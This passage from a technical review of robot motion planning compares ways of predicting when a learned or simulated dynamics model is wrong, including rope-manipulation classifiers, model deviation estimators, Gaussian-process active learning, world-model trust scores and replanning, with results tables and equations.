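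The bound is also loose. During training, one can control the mismatch only through a larger quantity, the mismatch plus the information that a skill carries about its actions. Once this sum reaches 2 nats, about enough to distinguish seven equally likely alternatives, the penalty calculated from it reaches $B$, and the bound no longer rules out any error.

The bound covers only a single prediction, for candidates the planner hasn't yet selected. An 80-step plan chains 20 predictions, and each round of CEM moves the search towards skills with low predicted cost and away from the starting Gaussian. On the two-room navigation task with goals 80 steps away, picking the best of 9,000 initial samples succeeded 94% of the time, while 30 rounds of CEM over the same skills succeeded 69%. Couso Coddou and colleagues propose keeping later rounds close to the starting distribution as well.

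## Predicting model error directly

Counts, distances, densities and ensembles all estimate model error indirectly. If some failed attempts are acceptable, a robot can instead execute plans, record each prediction's error, and train a second model to predict that error from the state and action. This also works for dynamics models that weren't fitted to data, such as a set of equations or a physics simulator. Coverage diagnostics don't apply to those models because they have no training data.

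### Learning from executed plans

*Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning* (McConachie, Power et al., 2020) applies the idea to moving a rope past hooks. Two grippers hold the rope's ends and must carry it through narrow slits. Simulating the rope is too slow for a planner that checks many moves, so the planner tracks only a virtual elastic band, the shortest path through the rope between the grippers. The band has no slack, so the planner can't predict when a loose loop will catch on a hook.

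McConachie and colleagues generated 4,190 plans in one simulated scene, executed them, and compared the predicted band with the real one before and after each of 562,177 transitions.

| Predicted and real band before the move | After the move | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | Reliable |
| Close | Far apart | Unreliable |
| Far apart | Either | Unreliable |

In the last row, the prediction was already wrong before this move, so the comparison can't show whether the model would have predicted the move correctly from the right starting point. McConachie and colleagues chose the cautious label. As a side effect, the classifier learned to avoid contact with objects, even though many rope tasks require it.

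The planner, a tree search like the one Knuth and colleagues used, rejects moves that the classifier labels unreliable. It accepts about one in 9,000 of these moves at random, because rejecting them all left it with no moves from some starting positions. The table gives successes in 30 attempts and average planning times, excluding the time spent smoothing each plan.

| Scene | Success without classifier | Success with classifier | Planning time without | Planning time with |
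|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hook, short rope | 18 | 30 | 0.6 s | 14.6 s |
| One hook, regular rope (training scene) | 20 | 29 | 3.7 s | 17.3 s |
| One hook, long rope | 23 | 29 | 6.8 s | 51.9 s |
| One hook, very long rope | 18 | 27 | 12.4 s | 15.4 s |
| Several hooks | 9 | 13 | 11.5 s | 44.1 s |
| Hook between the grippers | 0 | 20 | 3.7 s | 28.7 s |
| Engine | 1 | 10 | 4.8 s | 2.0 s |

The gains carried over to ropes and scenes that the classifier had never trained on, although the gain with several hooks is small enough to be due to chance. McConachie and colleagues found that some classifiers with lower validation accuracy led to equally good or better plans in some scenes. A classifier that wrongly rejects the only way through a slit does more harm than one that makes the same number of mistakes in open space.

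### Predicting the size of the miss

LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, replaced the yes-or-no label with a number. Their model deviation estimator predicts $\hat d_M(s,a)$, the distance between the next state that model $M$ predicts and the one the robot will observe. The model's precondition is the set of transitions for which that distance is tolerable:

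$$\mathrm{pre}(M) = \{(s,a) : \hat d_M(s,a) < d_{\max}\}.$$

The tolerance $d_{\max}$ can vary with the task without retraining the estimator. LaGrassa and Kroemer set it to 8 cm for dropping a steel rod into an open box and 5 cm for dropping it into a drawer.

Underestimating a miss can ruin an attempt, while overestimating one only makes the planner cautious. The training loss therefore counts underestimates three times as heavily:

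$$L = 3\max(0,\,d-\hat d)^2 + \max(0,\,\hat d-d)^2.$$

Suppose a drop misses by 2 cm half the time and by 10 cm the other half. An error predictor trained with ordinary squared error would predict 6 cm, while one trained with this loss would predict 8 cm. With a tolerance of 7 cm, the planner rejects the drop only if it uses the second prediction.

Their robot had three models of its actions. One set of equations assumed that a gripped rod stays rigidly attached to the gripper, another described only the drawer, and a physics simulator was slow but covered everything. For each transition, the planner could use the fastest model whose precondition included it. If no model qualified, the planner discarded the transition.

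On the drawer task, planning took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 103 seconds when the simulator handled every transition. On the box task, it took 0.4 seconds instead of 31. Plans that used only the rigid-attachment model often failed because the plan that scored best tended to grip the rod near its end. A real rod held there pivots and either falls or hits the container. The estimators steered the planner towards gripping the middle. Each task had only ten test starts, so the speed gains are better established than the gains in reliability.

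### Where closeness to the data misleads

LaGrassa and Kroemer argue that distance-based trusted domains use closeness to the training data as a proxy for accuracy, and that the two don't always match on a real robot. But neither their study nor the other rope and watering studies discussed here tested a distance-based planner or compared an error predictor with ensemble disagreement, so none of them shows that predicting error directly is better.

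*Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2024) includes a task that illustrates the argument. A simulated robot waters a plant in a container, using a neural network trained on pours without a plant. The network's input describes the positions of the two containers and the amount of water in each. A pour from above can match a training pour in all of these variables and still splash off the leaves. Executing a few pours reveals the problem. No count, distance or density computed from the input variables could do so, and the members of an ensemble trained on the same pours would not be expected to disagree.

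A planner can also measure distance from known failures instead of from training data. LaGrassa and Kroemer describe an earlier planner, CMAX, that draws balls around points where the model was wrong. It treats the model as reliable everywhere else, including regions far from the data, which a trusted domain would exclude. An error predictor's output in unexplored regions depends on how it extrapolates.

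### The error predictor extrapolates too

An error predictor is itself a learned model, and it is often trained on very little data. LaGrassa and Kroemer trained theirs on 26 real trajectories for the box and 17 for the drawer, and extended this data by swapping the two rods and adding noise. They give no formal guarantee that the resulting preconditions are correct.

Predicting a dynamics model's error is easier than predicting the dynamics. *Focused Adaptation of Dynamics Models for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Mitrano, LaGrassa et al., 2022) represents a rope as 25 points in three dimensions, so its dynamics model must predict 75 numbers, while its error predictor must predict only one.

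But the planner can also exploit mistakes in the error predictor. McConachie and colleagues collected training data by running the planner without a classifier, so that the classifier would be trained on the kinds of moves it would later classify. Once the classifier blocks the usual route, the planner tries others, which may not appear in the training data. Any that the classifier wrongly accepts will get through.

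Small error rates also add up over a plan. The classifier was right on 91% of held-out transitions, and the training plans averaged 134 transitions. If each transition had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly accepted, 74% of plans of that length would contain at least one wrongly accepted transition. Real mistakes cluster, so the true share would probably be lower.

Overestimated errors are harder to correct than underestimated ones. If the predictor underestimates a move's error, the robot tries the move, misses, and records the miss, but if it overestimates the error, the planner rejects the move and the robot never collects the data that would correct the prediction. Mitrano and colleagues therefore accept 1% of the moves with high predicted error during learning.

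FOCUS starts with a dynamics model of a rope in free space and adapts it to a scene with obstacles. Training gives most weight to transitions that the model already predicts fairly well, and an error predictor keeps the planner away from the rest. In simulation, a version that trained the dynamics model equally on all transitions never found a path to the goal, because its predictions weren't accurate enough anywhere to meet the planner's error limit.

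On a real two-armed robot, FOCUS placed the rope under a mock engine in 15 of 32 attempts, compared with 11 of 32 for a method with neither the error predictor nor the selective training. That difference could easily be due to chance, since it comes from one training run per method. The comparison also doesn't show how much each component contributed.

### Choosing which transitions to execute

Real attempts are slow and sometimes destructive, so it pays to choose them well. LaGrassa and colleagues use a Gaussian process as the error predictor, which gives both an expected miss $\mu(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$. After training, the planner accepts a transition only if

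$$\mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a) < d_{\max},$$

with $\beta = 2$. During training, the robot repeats four steps.

1. Draw a start and a goal like those it will face later.
2. Plan several different trajectories to the goal.
3. Score each step by $\mu - c\sigma$, where $c$ sets how much uncertainty counts in a step's favour. Combine the scores into one for each trajectory and choose the lowest.
4. Execute that trajectory, and refit the predictor after every few trajectories.

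With $c = 1$, a pour with an expected miss of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.01, one with 0.06 and 0.08 scores −0.02, and one with 0.30 and 0.05 scores 0.25. The robot executes the second pour, which may be accurate and from which it can learn more than from the first. It skips the third, which is almost certainly bad.

The standard deviation of a Gaussian process grows with distance from the recorded points, so this error predictor has its own coverage diagnostic, computed on the recorded misses. Suppose that far from every executed pour the expected miss is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, with a tolerance of 0.1. The planner would accept the pour based on the expected miss alone, but with $\beta = 2$ the left side is 0.2, so the planner rejects it. LaGrassa and colleagues start training with $\beta$ near −2, which lets the robot explore such pours, and raise it gradually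 to about 2. The standard deviation also includes randomness in the outcome, so the search sometimes favours pours that are merely unpredictable.

On the real robot, each training pour took about three minutes, including setup and planning. LaGrassa and colleagues report an improvement of about 80% after four pours, or 12 minutes. They tested each round on only five problems and simplified the task by fixing the starting position and giving the predictor only the action as input. The simulated version used 100 pours per run, which would take five hours on the real robot.

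Most of the benefit on hardware came from practising on trajectories that lead to the goal. Choosing among those trajectories by score added a modest gain in later rounds. In one scenario, a predictor trained on random actions classified transitions accurately, but the planner never found a plan with it because the training data contained too few transitions relevant to the task. The method also has trouble with anything the state omits. If the leaves move between pours, the predictor treats the difference as noise and may reject pours that would have worked. Gaussian processes also don't scale directly to states with many variables.

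### A trust score without measured misses

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* also gives each transition a trust score, but nothing in its training fits that score to the size of a miss. The method applies to world models whose latent state consists of categories. It treats the network's output for each category as an amount of evidence, adds these up to a total $S$, and defines the doubt about a transition as

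$$u = \frac{W}{W+S},$$

where $W$ is a constant, usually 2. If the model were a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, $S$ would be the number of times the pair occurred in training. The doubt would be 1 for a new pair, 0.2 after 8 recordings and 0.01 after 198. In a network, one training term fits the predictions to what really came next, and another pulls the evidence towards zero wherever the first doesn't hold it up. The result is a learned count, closer to Kim and Oh's method than to a model deviation estimator.

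Trust in a step is roughly $1-u$, where $u$ is the doubt about that step, and the method multiplies these values along the imagined rollout. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 each reduce the trust to 0.37, and it can't recover afterwards because every later state depends on those two steps.

The paper checks the trust score against measured error. In each training run, the model predicted 15 steps ahead from 480 real states, and the test discarded the least trusted fifth of all predicted steps. On Cheetah, this lowered the average error of the remaining steps by 32%, compared with 19% when discarding by each step's own doubt. But later steps tend to have larger errors, and on three tasks, discarding by step number did about as well as discarding by trust. Among steps at the same step number, discarding by trust still removed some error on all three tasks, up to 23%, so trust carries some information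 about error that step number does not.

The doubt signal is less useful for estimating how large the error is. During one training run, doubt about the first imagined step fell by half while the prediction error fell about 25-fold.

Another test replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. With DreamerV3, a widely used world model, the doubt on Cheetah rose to 2.33 times its normal level, while distance to training states and ensemble disagreement hardly changed (0.95 and 1.04 times). But these ratios depend on each score's scale. A score that always rose from 10.0 to 10.5 would detect every random rollout with a ratio of only 1.05.

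In a maze demonstration, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty estimate stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps instead of 362. The estimate rose because a dead end had been repainted, although its walls had not moved. Turning back from a dead end would have helped regardless of why the estimate rose.

### Correcting mistakes by replanning

In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) mention a learned trust classifier but decide against using one. Their planner grows a tree of imagined states in DINO-WM. It relies on model predictive control, starting a new search from a new camera image after every few actions, so earlier prediction errors don't carry over.

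The experiment used a real arm to push a 5 cm cube to within 2.5 cm of a target. In ten of the 30 problems, the arm first had to go around the cube. The two tree searches differ in how they choose which branch to extend. MPPI resembles CEM but weights all its samples instead of keeping the best few.

| Planner | Solved, all 30 problems | Solved, 10 detours | Median replans on detours |
|---|---|---|---|
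| Tree search (RRT) | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Tree search (KPIECE) | 28 | 8 | 4 |
| CEM | 23 | 5 | 7.5 |
| MPPI | 23 | 5 | 7 |

All four planners replanned and none used a classifier, so the table shows the benefit of tree search but not of a classifier. A classifier could have added little here, since 29 of the 30 problems were solved without one. The world model had also trained on about 150,000 transitions of the same arm pushing blocks, so large errors may have been rare.

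Replanning works well for this task because a bad push leaves the cube only a little out of place, where the camera can see it and the arm can push it again. It works less well if the model repeats its mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that a rope will clear a hook, the planner may choose the same motion again after the rope gets stuck, unless the robot updates the model or, like CMAX, records where the model was wrong. Replanning is also easy to combine with error prediction. When testing FOCUS, Mitrano and colleagues used the error predictor to choose plans, and also stopped and replanned whenever the rope strayed too far from the prediction.

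A single mistake can be irreversible. LaGrassa and Kroemer give the examples of a rod that lands in a confined space in a position where the gripper can't pick it up, and water that spills out of its container. If each action carries a 2% risk of such a mistake, about a third of 20-action attempts will fail, however often the robot replans. The planner therefore has to reject risky actions before the robot executes them. To learn which actions are risky from measured prediction errors, the robot must make some of these mistakes in training, which is acceptable with a watering can but much less so with a welding torch.
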